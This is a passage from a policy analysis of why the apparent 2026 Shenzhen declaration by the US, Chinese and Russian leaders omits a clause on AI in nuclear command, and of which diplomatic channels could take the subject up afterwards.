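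| Nuclear weapons | No nuclear war, a dialogue on risks, non-proliferation and eventual elimination | Preventing the spread of nuclear weapons | No nuclear war and a dialogue on risks, in the declaration only |
| Result | "Consensus" on safeguarding peace | "If not agreement, then mutual understanding" | Excellent relationships, 12 out of 10 |
| Left for later | Regular exchanges and crisis communication | Further agreements, in this format or another | The dialogue, without a date |

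All the evidence that AI came up in the three-way meeting traces back to Putin. He made the offer that Xinhua reported, and he told journalists that the leaders had talked about the subject. That statement would be accurate even if he alone had raised it, in one sentence of a prepared speech, and neither Trump nor Xi had replied. The list in which Xinhua placed the offer also reads more like prepared remarks than a record of the free discussion that Putin enjoyed. But Putin said "we", which would be an odd word for a subject that only he had mentioned.

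The AI references come from Russia's leader, even though his government had done the most to avoid a promise about AI in nuclear command. International cooperation on AI governance is usually about civilian matters such as technical standards, access to the technology and its misuse, so Russia can offer it without accepting any restriction on its nuclear forces. The offer also presents Moscow as an equal partner in a field led by the United States and China.

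Trump's interview is probably the best evidence that the three leaders did not privately affirm human control over the decision to launch nuclear weapons. He had wanted a nuclear result, was eager to call the summit a triumph, and brought up AI guardrails himself, but he did not mention such a promise. It would have helped him far more than a vague understanding with Xi, and would have let him claim to have gone further than Biden did in Lima. He might have kept quiet if the leaders had agreed to let their officials work on the idea first. That remains possible, because none of the three governments is known to have denied that the subject came up.

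## Why the declaration has no clause on AI

None of the three governments is known to have explained why the Shenzhen declaration leaves out AI, or to have said that anyone proposed including it. Any explanation has to be inferred from what they wrote before the meeting and what their officials said afterwards.

The negotiators may never have drafted a sentence on AI, may have drafted one and dropped it when a government objected, or may have agreed to defer the subject. The same motive could fit more than one of these accounts. China's dislike of three-way nuclear talks, for example, could have led negotiators to drop a draft or discouraged them from writing one. Six explanations fit the public record to some degree, and each leads to different expectations.

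| Explanation | What one would expect if it were right |
|---|---|
| AI was only an idea among officials | No official mention beforehand, no draft wording and no complaints afterwards |
| China accepted only general words because its arsenal is smaller | Nothing on arsenals, but no Chinese objection to a promise that costs no warheads |
| The Trump administration opposes international rules on AI | American resistance even to narrow promises on AI |
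| Russia did not want to limit its systems, or cared more about other points | Russian resistance to a short promise, and Russian gains elsewhere in the text |
| The governments could not agree on scope in time | Competing versions and a wish to continue |
| The governments left AI for the nuclear-risk dialogue | Officials naming AI as a subject for that dialogue |

### The China–Russia statement of May 2026

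Xi and Putin had set out many of their shared positions in writing six months before Shenzhen. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping and Russian President Vladimir Putin Meet the Press* (2026) records that they signed a joint statement in Beijing on 20 May. *China and Russia agree joint statement on Further Strengthening Comprehensive Strategic Cooperation* includes a machine translation of the Chinese text, which runs to more than 11,700 words.

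In one short sentence on nuclear arms control talks between China, the United States and Russia, Russia "respects" China's position. The verb is cautious. Putin did not endorse China's refusal to take part, which left Peskov free to say in October that Russia was ready to discuss disarmament or to leave it alone. By 17 November, two days before the summit, Peskov was saying that arms control was for Russia and the United States to discuss, according to a headline from the news agency RIA Novosti. That brought Moscow publicly closer to Beijing's view of who should negotiate.

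China praised Russia's proposal that Moscow and Washington keep to New START's main limits after the treaty expired, and Beijing and Moscow both blamed the United States when this did not happen. OSW (2026), a research institute in Warsaw, described this as a Chinese endorsement of a freeze at the treaty's ceilings. The endorsement did not constrain Beijing, because the ceilings apply only to the other two countries. The limit of 1,550 deployed warheads was also more than twice China's whole stockpile at the start of 2025.

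Xi and Putin supported international cooperation on AI and opposed "some countries", clearly meaning the United States, using the technology to preserve their dominance. They also reaffirmed further cooperation on military AI. The only forum they named was the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, which works under a convention on conventional arms and so does not deal with nuclear command.

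Asia Society, a research and cultural organisation in New York, found the pledge on military applications alarming, but an earlier declaration suggests a milder reading. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *JOINT STATEMENT by the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (2025) is the official English version of that declaration, which concerns strategic stability and dates from 8 May 2025. In it, the two leaders, who reaffirmed the declaration in 2026, noted a need for cooperation "on the issues of" military AI, primarily in the same expert group. That sounds more like diplomats coordinating their positions than engineers building weapons together, though the two governments also mentioned a bilateral format without saying what it would involve.

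The 2025 declaration deals mainly with nuclear danger and missile defence, along with space, biological and chemical weapons, but does not mention AI in nuclear command. Xi had affirmed human control with Biden in Lima less than six months earlier. If Beijing had wanted Moscow to join that position, the declaration was the obvious place to do it. Either China did not ask or Russia did not agree, and the same holds for the passages on AI and nuclear arms in the 2026 statement.

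Other parts of the Shenzhen declaration resemble what Xi and Putin had already agreed. In May 2026 they wrote that heads of state enjoy "absolute personal immunity" from foreign criminal jurisdiction, and point 3 of the declaration is a softer version of this. In 2025 they had also reaffirmed the sentence on nuclear war. Trump could join them on immunity because he shared their hostility to the International Criminal Court. Putin could likewise have joined the American–Chinese position on human control, since the two countries had already agreed on a text.

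### China's objection to three-way talks

In August 2025 China's foreign ministry said it was neither reasonable nor realistic to expect China to join nuclear disarmament talks with the United States and Russia. China had also suspended its arms control consultations with Washington in July 2024 to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. The size of its arsenal is therefore only part of the explanation, because Beijing also withholds nuclear talks over other disputes.

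China's view of military AI is more accommodating. In a position paper for a UN weapons meeting in December 2021, it asked states, especially the major powers, to develop military AI prudently and responsibly and not to seek absolute military advantage through it. It also wanted weapons to stay under human control. The words "prudent and responsible" reappear in the Lima statement, which suggests that Chinese diplomats heavily influenced that part of it.

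Alexei Maslov, who heads Moscow State University's Institute of Asian and African Countries, expected AI to come up in Shenzhen partly because China talks about it constantly. In *Expert Names One of the Important Topics to Be Discussed in Shenzhen* (Vesti), Kondratyeva (2026) quoted him as saying that China had adopted a series of laws on the ethical use of AI, including in security, so that particular people make the key decisions.

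China's position explains very well why the leaders did not promise nuclear cuts. As Renshaw and Hunnicutt reported, the declaration does not mention negotiations on a three-way reduction treaty, which Trump had sought since his first term. China's position does much less to explain why the declaration has no clause on AI. A promise to keep nuclear use under human control does not require counting warheads, and Xi had already made that promise once. He also accepted a three-way nuclear dialogue in Shenzhen, which was a bigger concession than repeating the promise would have been.

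Beijing might still have worried that a harmless three-way rule on nuclear forces would lead to three-way arms control. Maslov suggested another reason for caution. He thought the United States was interested in the subject largely as a way to test the limits of China's AI development, because Washington fears that China is concentrating the technology on its defence industry and nuclear arsenal. If Chinese officials thought so too, they would have resisted any clause that led to questions about their systems, though the Lima sentence does not lead to any.

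### American opposition to international rules

The Trump administration has consistently opposed international control of AI in public. In September 2025 Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to take central control of AI. The administration also voted against the UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, and Trump repeated his opposition to international regulation at APEC on the day of the summit.

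Yet Trump has accepted international arrangements that involve AI when they were about security and did not restrict American companies. In the same week as Kratsios's speech, Trump told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system. CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), a report from a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, records that Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

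The Lima sentence would also have changed nothing in American law or practice. Congress had already written the principle of human action into the defence authorisation act of December 2024, and the Trump administration is not known to have rejected that principle. American opposition to rules therefore explains why the declaration has no broad clause on AI far better than it explains why there is no narrow one.

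A clause covering AI in "critical weapons systems", the phrase used by the *South China Morning Post*'s sources, would have been particularly unwelcome in Washington because it could have included Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile defence for the United States. The system would need a great deal of automation because it would have minutes or less to track missiles and assign interceptors. China and Russia condemned Golden Dome in their 2025 and 2026 statements and would have had good reason to want it covered, but there is no evidence that they tried.

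In his opening remarks in Shenzhen, Trump called for stronger control over nuclear arsenals, according to the Russian business broadcaster BFM's *Leaders of Russia, China and the US End Their Meeting at the APEC Summit* (2026). None of his reported remarks at the three-way meeting connects AI with nuclear weapons. The United States may simply not have pressed for an AI clause, without being opposed to one.

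### Russia's reasons to stay silent

Of the three governments, only Russia had never accepted the Lima sentence or anything like it, and it was reportedly alone in opposing a reference to the subject at the NPT conference in the spring. Russian reluctance is therefore the most natural explanation for the missing clause, and Russian documents suggest several motives.

One reason is Russia's nuclear doctrine of November 2024. Among the conditions in which Russia may use nuclear weapons, it lists the receipt of reliable information about a massive launch of missiles, aircraft or drones that cross its border. It does not specify who or what judges whether the information is reliable. A rule on AI in warning assessment would therefore affect one of Russia's declared grounds for nuclear use, while a rule on the final decision would not, because the doctrine already reserves that decision to the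 president.

Russia has also long feared that an enemy could kill its leaders before they can respond. In the 2025 declaration, Moscow and Beijing complained of forward-deployed weapons that could carry out "decapitating and disarming strikes", and of missiles with short flight times. Perimeter exists for this situation, so Russian planners have a stronger interest than most in keeping some automation available. Maslov said Russia's nuclear control is "built differently", although he thought Russia was still interested in discussing AI. He did not explain the difference, and may have meant Perimeter or just a different chain of command.

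Russian diplomats have also resisted common standards for human control. In a 2022 paper for the UN group on autonomous weapons, Russia accepted that people should control such weapons but wanted each state to choose the forms and methods. A one-line promise on nuclear use would be compatible with that position because it leaves the methods open, but a testing requirement or a definition of "meaningful" control would not be.

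Russia's relations with Washington were another factor. Sergei Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister responsible for arms control, said in June 2026 that Moscow had noticed American signals about discussing some aspects of strategic stability. He added that a full dialogue would require certain conditions, including a change in American policy towards Russia (Kartashov, 2026, *Ryabkov: Russia Notes Signals from the US on Strategic Stability*, in the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta). China and Russia set a similar condition in their 2025 declaration, where they wrote that joint work to reduce strategic risks cannot last unless the participants stop encroaching on one another's core interests. Moscow could see a separate agreement on AI as helping to manage a confrontation whose causes Washington had not addressed.

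Another possibility is that Russia did not object to anything and spent its effort elsewhere. Three governments negotiating a 220-word text will not press equally hard on every subject, and Putin had a personal stake in the point about immunity and the ICC, which he got.

But the case against Russia is circumstantial. No account of the Shenzhen preparations describes a Russian official objecting to an AI clause, and the story about the spring conference comes from one news agency. Putin was the leader who said publicly that the three had discussed AI. The same day, according to RT, he claimed a global Russian advantage in AI. This claim is hard to reconcile with Asia Society's report that Moscow hoped to run its flagship AI model on Chinese chips. It might make him less willing to accept limits, or he might only have been promoting Russian AI. The Lima sentence fits Russia's own doctrine,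 so Putin could have accepted it without changing anything in his forces.

### A few weeks to agree on scope

Disagreement over scope would explain why the reported discussions produced no clause, even if no government opposed the idea. Governments that disagree over a definition often prefer to leave the subject out.

The timing supports this explanation. The United States publicly asked for a promise of human control in May 2024, and China then took six months to agree to a single sentence with one other government. Ushakov announced the start of preparations for the three-way meeting only 25 days before it took place, although officials may have begun earlier. According to Kondratyeva, media were reporting on 16 November that the leaders would meet without an agreed agenda.

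A shortage of time cannot be the whole explanation, however, because two of the governments had already accepted a short version. Negotiators who run out of time on an ambitious text usually fall back on old language, as they did here with the sentence on nuclear war. If the governments wanted something on AI but could not agree on its scope, the Lima sentence was the obvious fallback, and only Russia would have needed fresh approval for it. Russia's defence ministry and general staff would both have expected a say, and 25 days may not have been enough. The lack of time therefore matters mainly in combination with Russian doubts.

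### What officials said about follow-up

If the governments had agreed to defer AI to the nuclear-risk dialogue, their officials would probably have said so when describing the next steps. The Russian statements are the most detailed, but they are not very consistent.

Ryabkov was asked on 20 November, the day after the summit, whether nuclear arms control talks might resume. He said the meeting could become a starting point, but that there were no grounds to expect negotiations soon, let alone to discuss their format. He ruled out for now a "formalised dialogue in this sphere", with the United States alone or with China as well, according to RIA Novosti's *Ryabkov Assesses the Possibility of Resuming Dialogue on Nuclear Arms* (2026).

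Ryabkov's answer is hard to reconcile with the declaration, in which his president had just promised a three-country nuclear dialogue. The most charitable reading is that he was answering a question about arms control, meaning limits on weapons, whereas the leaders promised talks on risks and proliferation. His word "formalised" also leaves room for informal meetings. Even so, an official who expected early three-way work on AI in nuclear command could easily have said so.

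Kommersant's *Ryabkov: No Grounds Yet to Continue Dialogue on Nuclear Arms Control* (2026) adds that Ryabkov thought it rash to reduce security to nuclear weapons alone, because new kinds of arms are appearing. These could include weapons that use AI. If so, Russia might welcome AI in a wide discussion that also covered missile defence and conventional missiles, but refuse to discuss nuclear command separately. That would fit Russia's usual insistence on addressing all the factors in strategic stability together, and it would make quick progress on a single AI clause unlikely.

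Five days later Ushakov was more encouraging, saying that the three foreign ministries would keep working on the questions the leaders had discussed and might return to reducing nuclear risks. The headline of Life.ru's *Ushakov: Russia, China and the US Will Continue to Discuss Reducing Nuclear Risks* (2026) presented that possibility as certain. AI could be among those questions, since Putin had said that the leaders discussed it, but Ushakov is not reported to have named it. Wang Yi spoke only of continued coordination at working level.

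Washington and Beijing could also discuss nuclear command without Russia in the American–Chinese dialogue on AI, which already existed on paper. This option weakens the case for deferring the subject to the three-way dialogue in particular, though it could have made both governments less anxious to have a clause in Shenzhen.

### Dropped, deferred or never proposed

The evidence best supports the view that no government put forward a formal draft sentence on AI in nuclear command. Officials probably discussed the subject, as the *South China Morning Post*'s sources said. But none of those sources is reported to have described a draft, and no government is known to have complained that another had blocked one.

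That silence is weak evidence that no sentence on AI was dropped. A report that Russia had opposed the AI language came out after the NPT conference, but that conference involved well over a hundred delegations, many of them frustrated. Only three governments negotiated in Shenzhen, and all of them wanted the summit to look like a success, so a dropped sentence could easily remain secret for a few weeks.

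The three leaders' priorities also suggest that none of them pushed for a clause on AI. Trump wanted to talk about arsenals, Putin was concerned with the ICC and Ukraine, and Xi wanted a successful summit without limits on Chinese weapons. Each could have accepted a sentence on human control, Putin perhaps reluctantly, but it was not a top priority for any of them.

The main evidence that a clause on AI was dropped is Ushakov's description of "hard consultations" over the text, together with Russia's record. AI may have made the consultations hard, but so equally may arms reductions, oil or the exact wording on international courts, all of which had more direct consequences for the leaders. The explanation that AI was deferred has the least support. The promised talks on "nuclear risks" could cover AI, but that is poor evidence that anyone agreed to postpone the subject.

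A rough estimate is 60% that no government proposed a formal sentence, 25% that one did and the others dropped it, and 15% that the three agreed to defer the subject. One leaked draft could overturn these numbers. If a draft existed, Russia is the government most likely to have objected, because the other two had already agreed to the simplest version. Russian reluctance could also help explain why no draft existed, since American and Chinese officials knew Russia's record and had little reason to use their few weeks on a sentence they expected it to refuse.

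## Channels through which the subject can continue

After Shenzhen, governments could discuss AI in nuclear command through four channels: the new three-way nuclear-risk dialogue, the US–China talks on AI, the regular meetings of the five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT, and US–Russia contacts on a successor to New START. By early December 2026, only the US–China talks had produced anything on AI and military force, and Russia does not take part in them.

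### The nuclear-risk dialogue

Almost a week after the summit, the agreed dialogue had not begun. Ushakov said on 25 November that the three governments had not yet scheduled any consultations on nuclear risks, Life.ru reported, though he added that the foreign ministries could arrange them on their own. No date, venue or head of delegation is publicly known.

Ryabkov, who ruled out a "formalised" dialogue the day after the summit, is the obvious negotiator for Russia. His remark and Ushakov's leave room for informal meetings between diplomats, so the first contact may be a conversation on the sidelines of a larger conference. American and Chinese officials already talk this way. They met quietly at multilateral gatherings in 2026 to discuss the American allegation that China has resumed nuclear testing, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk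 Reduction* (2026). Their last meeting specifically on nuclear arms control was in November 2023.

China has usually said that it will not enter arms control with the United States or Russia until they make deep cuts. The association noticed that Xi left this condition out of his published remarks in Shenzhen. The omission alone does not show a change of policy, and Trump's comments to Fox News that morning suggest that China still holds to the condition in private. He said that when China is asked to stop building weapons, it asks whether he would give up 2,000 of his own. Such a cut would remove more than half of the American stockpile and still leave it nearly three times the size of China's at the start of 2025. Trump called deep reductions "a hard thing" for him, but talks limited to reducing risk would not depend on them.

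China suspended nuclear consultations in 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan, and it could refuse to begin the new dialogue if Trump approves a large sale. A package was still pending in May 2026, when ten Democrats on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee called on the administration to formally notify Congress of $14 billion in sales.

If officials do meet, advance notice of missile launches would be an easy first subject. Washington and Moscow have had an agreement on this since 1988, and Moscow and Beijing since 2009, but Washington and Beijing have none. A US–China agreement would help every warning centre, whether or not it uses AI, because an officer who expects a test launch is less likely to mistake it for an attack. Officials could also discuss AI, but only if someone proposed it.

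The next large gathering of leaders is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, mentions that meeting only in connection with import duties and the tariff truce. The G20 is an economic forum, and the Trump administration planned its year as chair around deregulation, energy and new technology. Trump and Xi could still tell their officials to set a date for the nuclear talks. A three-way session would also require Putin to travel to Florida.

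### American–Chinese talks on AI

The US and Chinese governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and held no second round before Biden left office. Trump revived the idea at his summit with Xi in Beijing in May 2026. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said there that the countries would set up a protocol for AI safety, and that the United States could hold talks because it was "in the lead", according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026).

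The proposed talks included how to keep the most advanced models away from non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminal groups. This subject is only marginally related to nuclear weapons. A group with a very capable model might break into a command network or feed it false data, which both governments would want to prevent. But a promise to guard models against theft does not limit how the governments use AI in their own forces.

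Xi's visit to Washington in September turned the proposal into a standing arrangement. Negotiators had prepared for this a few days earlier by discussing AI during consultations on economic and trade issues, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The governments then announced a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of the technology and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical. The White House used Trump's term "super intelligence" where Beijing wrote "AI", and promised the next exchange "by" November where Beijing wrote "in" November. Neither passage mentions nuclear weapons or armed forces.

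Xi and Trump expressed different views on AI in Washington. Xi said that AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears about it, the Manila Times reported in *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Trump also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

On 10 November, Bessent described a fuller agenda in which he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The phrase about human judgment could apply to a warning centre, but he used it alongside model testing, which mainly concerns AI companies.

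### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

The subject became explicitly military on 20 November, when Bessent told CNBC what Trump and Xi had agreed in their two-way meeting the day before. This account gives some content to the guardrails that Trump had mentioned only vaguely on his flight home. Bessent called the agreement one of the trip's major achievements and described it in three ways, which do not mean quite the same thing:

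| Bessent's words, as AsiaOne quoted them | What they would cover |
|---|---|
| "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" | Every military decision that AI makes, however small |
| "SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" | Major actions only, perhaps including their later stages |
| "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | The start of a major operation |

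A nuclear strike is a major military action, so all three versions cover it by implication. Unlike the Lima statement, they also cover large conventional attacks. But they are weaker on the human role. Biden and Xi promised human *control*, while Bessent spoke only of a human being *involved*, which would include an officer who merely confirms a machine's recommendation.

As reported, Bessent mentioned neither nuclear weapons nor Lima. So far as is publicly known, Trump has therefore not formally repeated the Lima statement, but his treasury secretary has said that Trump accepts most of its substance. The evidence is one American official's televised summary, whereas in 2024 both governments published the same sentence. A similarly worded Chinese text would make the understanding much firmer, and Beijing would have little reason to object to one, given Xi's remark in September and China's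 long-standing support for human control of weapons. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) pointed out on 28 November that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

If Bessent is right, Trump and Xi accepted a principle that covers nuclear launches on the same day that they signed a declaration with Putin that leaves AI out. It therefore seems unlikely that either of them would have objected in principle to a narrow sentence on AI in the declaration. They may not have thought of carrying the principle over from one meeting to the other, since the declaration's text was probably almost finished and different officials handled the AI talks.

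The channel's main weakness for nuclear purposes is its reliance on finance and trade officials. Bessent, its chief American spokesman, runs the Treasury, and the September discussions took place among trade negotiators. These officials can agree that a human should be involved, but they are poorly placed to specify what a warning officer should see on the screen or how long the officer needs to reject an alarm. Both sides would have to bring in their defence ministries to settle those details.

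The incident channel raises a similar problem. Its stated purpose is to let one government promptly warn the other about a serious AI incident, though some headlines compared it to a nuclear hotline. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that the governments had not said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. A government that used it to ask about a false missile warning would reveal a fault in one of its most secret systems. A line between civilian technology officials would be the wrong place for that call, and a line between commanders would suit it better. The two governments also agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

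The November round had not yet taken place when EconoTimes published its article two days before the summit. It is unclear whether officials held it afterwards, or whether the governments counted the leaders' conversation as the exchange they had promised.

Competition over chips may weaken the channel. Three days before Trump met Xi, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that analysts saw the new curbs and the unfinished tariff deal as tests of a fragile détente. Bessent insisted that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". He may be right in principle, but a trade dispute could still stop the meetings officials need to work out the details of the understanding.

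There is opposition in Washington too. The Senate Democrats welcomed the plan to discuss non-state actors in May, but warned that safety talks must not become "a Trojan Horse for technological surrender". They objected to sales of advanced chips to Alibaba and Tencent, which they said had direct ties to the Chinese military. Their complaint was about export controls, and a promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons would not require the US to sell China chips. Still, it shows how easily a future Congress could treat any AI agreement with Beijing as a concession.

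### The meetings of the five nuclear powers

The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France have met regularly as nuclear powers since 2009 in the P5 process, which they take turns coordinating. They use it to discuss their obligations under the NPT, and the talks have covered doctrine, risk reduction and the meaning of basic terms. China led the work on a common glossary of nuclear terms, which the five published in 2015. A rule on AI would also need agreed definitions before anything else.

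AI in nuclear command fits this mandate well. In June 2023 Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, proposed measures that the five could adopt together, including keeping a "human-in-the-loop" for the command, control and employment of nuclear weapons, notifying one another of missile launches, and opening crisis lines between the capitals. The five did not adopt them. Agreeing on human control would be easier now, because China has since accepted the principle and only Russia has not.

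Alice Saltini, then a researcher at the European Leadership Network, also argued for using the process in a 2023 study of how the five viewed AI in nuclear command. One advantage is that Russia and China already attend, so taking part would not be a diplomatic concession for either. The meetings are private and attract little attention, which suits governments that don't want to describe their warning systems. They also include Britain and France, whose 2022 promise with the United States went further than the Lima statement.

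The process has been less encouraging since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. It has continued mostly through experts and middle-ranking diplomats, who can compare views but cannot commit their leaders. The five act by consensus, so Russia could block a text here as easily as in a three-way meeting. The next NPT review conference, the usual deadline for the five to show some progress, is about five years away. The Shenzhen declaration does not mention the five-country format. The three leaders promised talks among their own countries, and Britain and France may reasonably take this as a sign that the larger powers prefer to meet without them.

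### Russia and the United States after New START

When New START expired in February 2026, Trump rejected an extension and called for nuclear experts to work on a "new, improved, and modernized" treaty. Lavrov told the Russian parliament that month that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. Either side can end this parallel restraint without notice, and neither can inspect the other's arsenal. The US and Russian militaries also agreed in February to restore high-level contacts, after talks in Abu Dhabi.

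Treaty negotiations have not followed. Washington broke off the strategic stability dialogue in 2022. The Biden administration later offered to resume nuclear talks separately from the war in Ukraine, but Lavrov refused in January 2024. Ryabkov's conditions in 2026 reflect a similar position. Ushakov, Witkoff and Kushner handle the most active channel between Moscow and Washington, but they are occupied with Ukraine.

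There is not yet an agenda to which AI could be added, and a treaty that counts warheads would be an unusual place to address it. But Washington and Moscow have more experience with faulty warnings than any other pair of governments. In a September 1971 agreement, negotiated alongside the first strategic arms limitation talks, each promised to maintain and improve its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised nuclear use. Each also promised to notify the other immediately if its warning systems detected unidentified objects, or showed signs of interference, that could create a risk of nuclear war.

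The 1971 agreement has no end date. Its duty to report a dangerous false detection applies whatever software produced the detection, because the text describes the danger rather than the equipment. Its clause on interference comes close to the reported idea of a ban on cyberattacks against nuclear command, though it only requires the victim to notify the other party and does not forbid the intrusion. China is not a party to the agreement, and extending these duties to Beijing would be more useful than another general statement about human control.

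The United States and Russia have prepared together for a software fault before. At the end of 1999, when many people feared that computers would fail as the date changed to 2000, Russian officers sat beside Americans at an air force base in Colorado and watched shared information on missile launches, so that they could immediately check a false warning on either side. In 2000 the two governments planned a permanent joint centre in Moscow, but disputes over matters such as taxes and liability kept it from opening. This kind of arrangement gives an officer a second source of evidence about a warning, which a promise of human control does not. It also requires more trust than Washington and Moscow have had for years.

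### Comparing the four

| Channel | Is AI in nuclear command within its mandate? | Position in early December 2026 | Most useful realistic result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-risk dialogue: United States, China, Russia | Probably, as a nuclear risk, but nobody has announced an agenda | No consultations scheduled as of 25 November | Russia accepts the Lima sentence; launch notices among all three |
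| AI dialogue: United States, China | By implication, through human involvement in major military actions | Principle described by Bessent; details missing | A published text and a working crisis line |
| P5 process: the three with Britain and France | Yes | No joint commitment on AI | Shared definitions, then a five-power promise |
| Successor to New START: United States, Russia | Only if the two choose to add it | No treaty negotiations | Updated duties to report false warnings |

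Specialists have mostly argued for individual channels rather than ranked them. Glaser has made the best case for the nuclear-risk dialogue, but Ryabkov's reluctance and the lack of any official whose job depends on its success are serious objections. Panda and McKeon advise doing the technical work early, which suggests using the P5 process or exchanges between scientists, where experts could define "involved" and "control" without waiting for a summit. But governments often don't use definitions that no leader asked for.

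Talks between the United States and China are the most likely to produce the next written promise on AI, because the two leaders have already agreed on the idea and expect to meet again within weeks. Such a promise would add fairly little to what the two countries agreed in Lima, but it would show that the principle has survived a change of American president.

Bringing in Russia would be more valuable, but only the other three channels can do it. Washington and Beijing could sensibly publish their understanding first, then propose its nuclear part to Moscow as an early item for the three-way dialogue. Putin would then be joining an existing position instead of negotiating a new one. However, Moscow might feel it was being asked to sign an American–Chinese text it had no part in shaping, and demand a concession in return, perhaps on missile defence. If it did, the P5 process would offer a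 lower-profile setting in which to try again.
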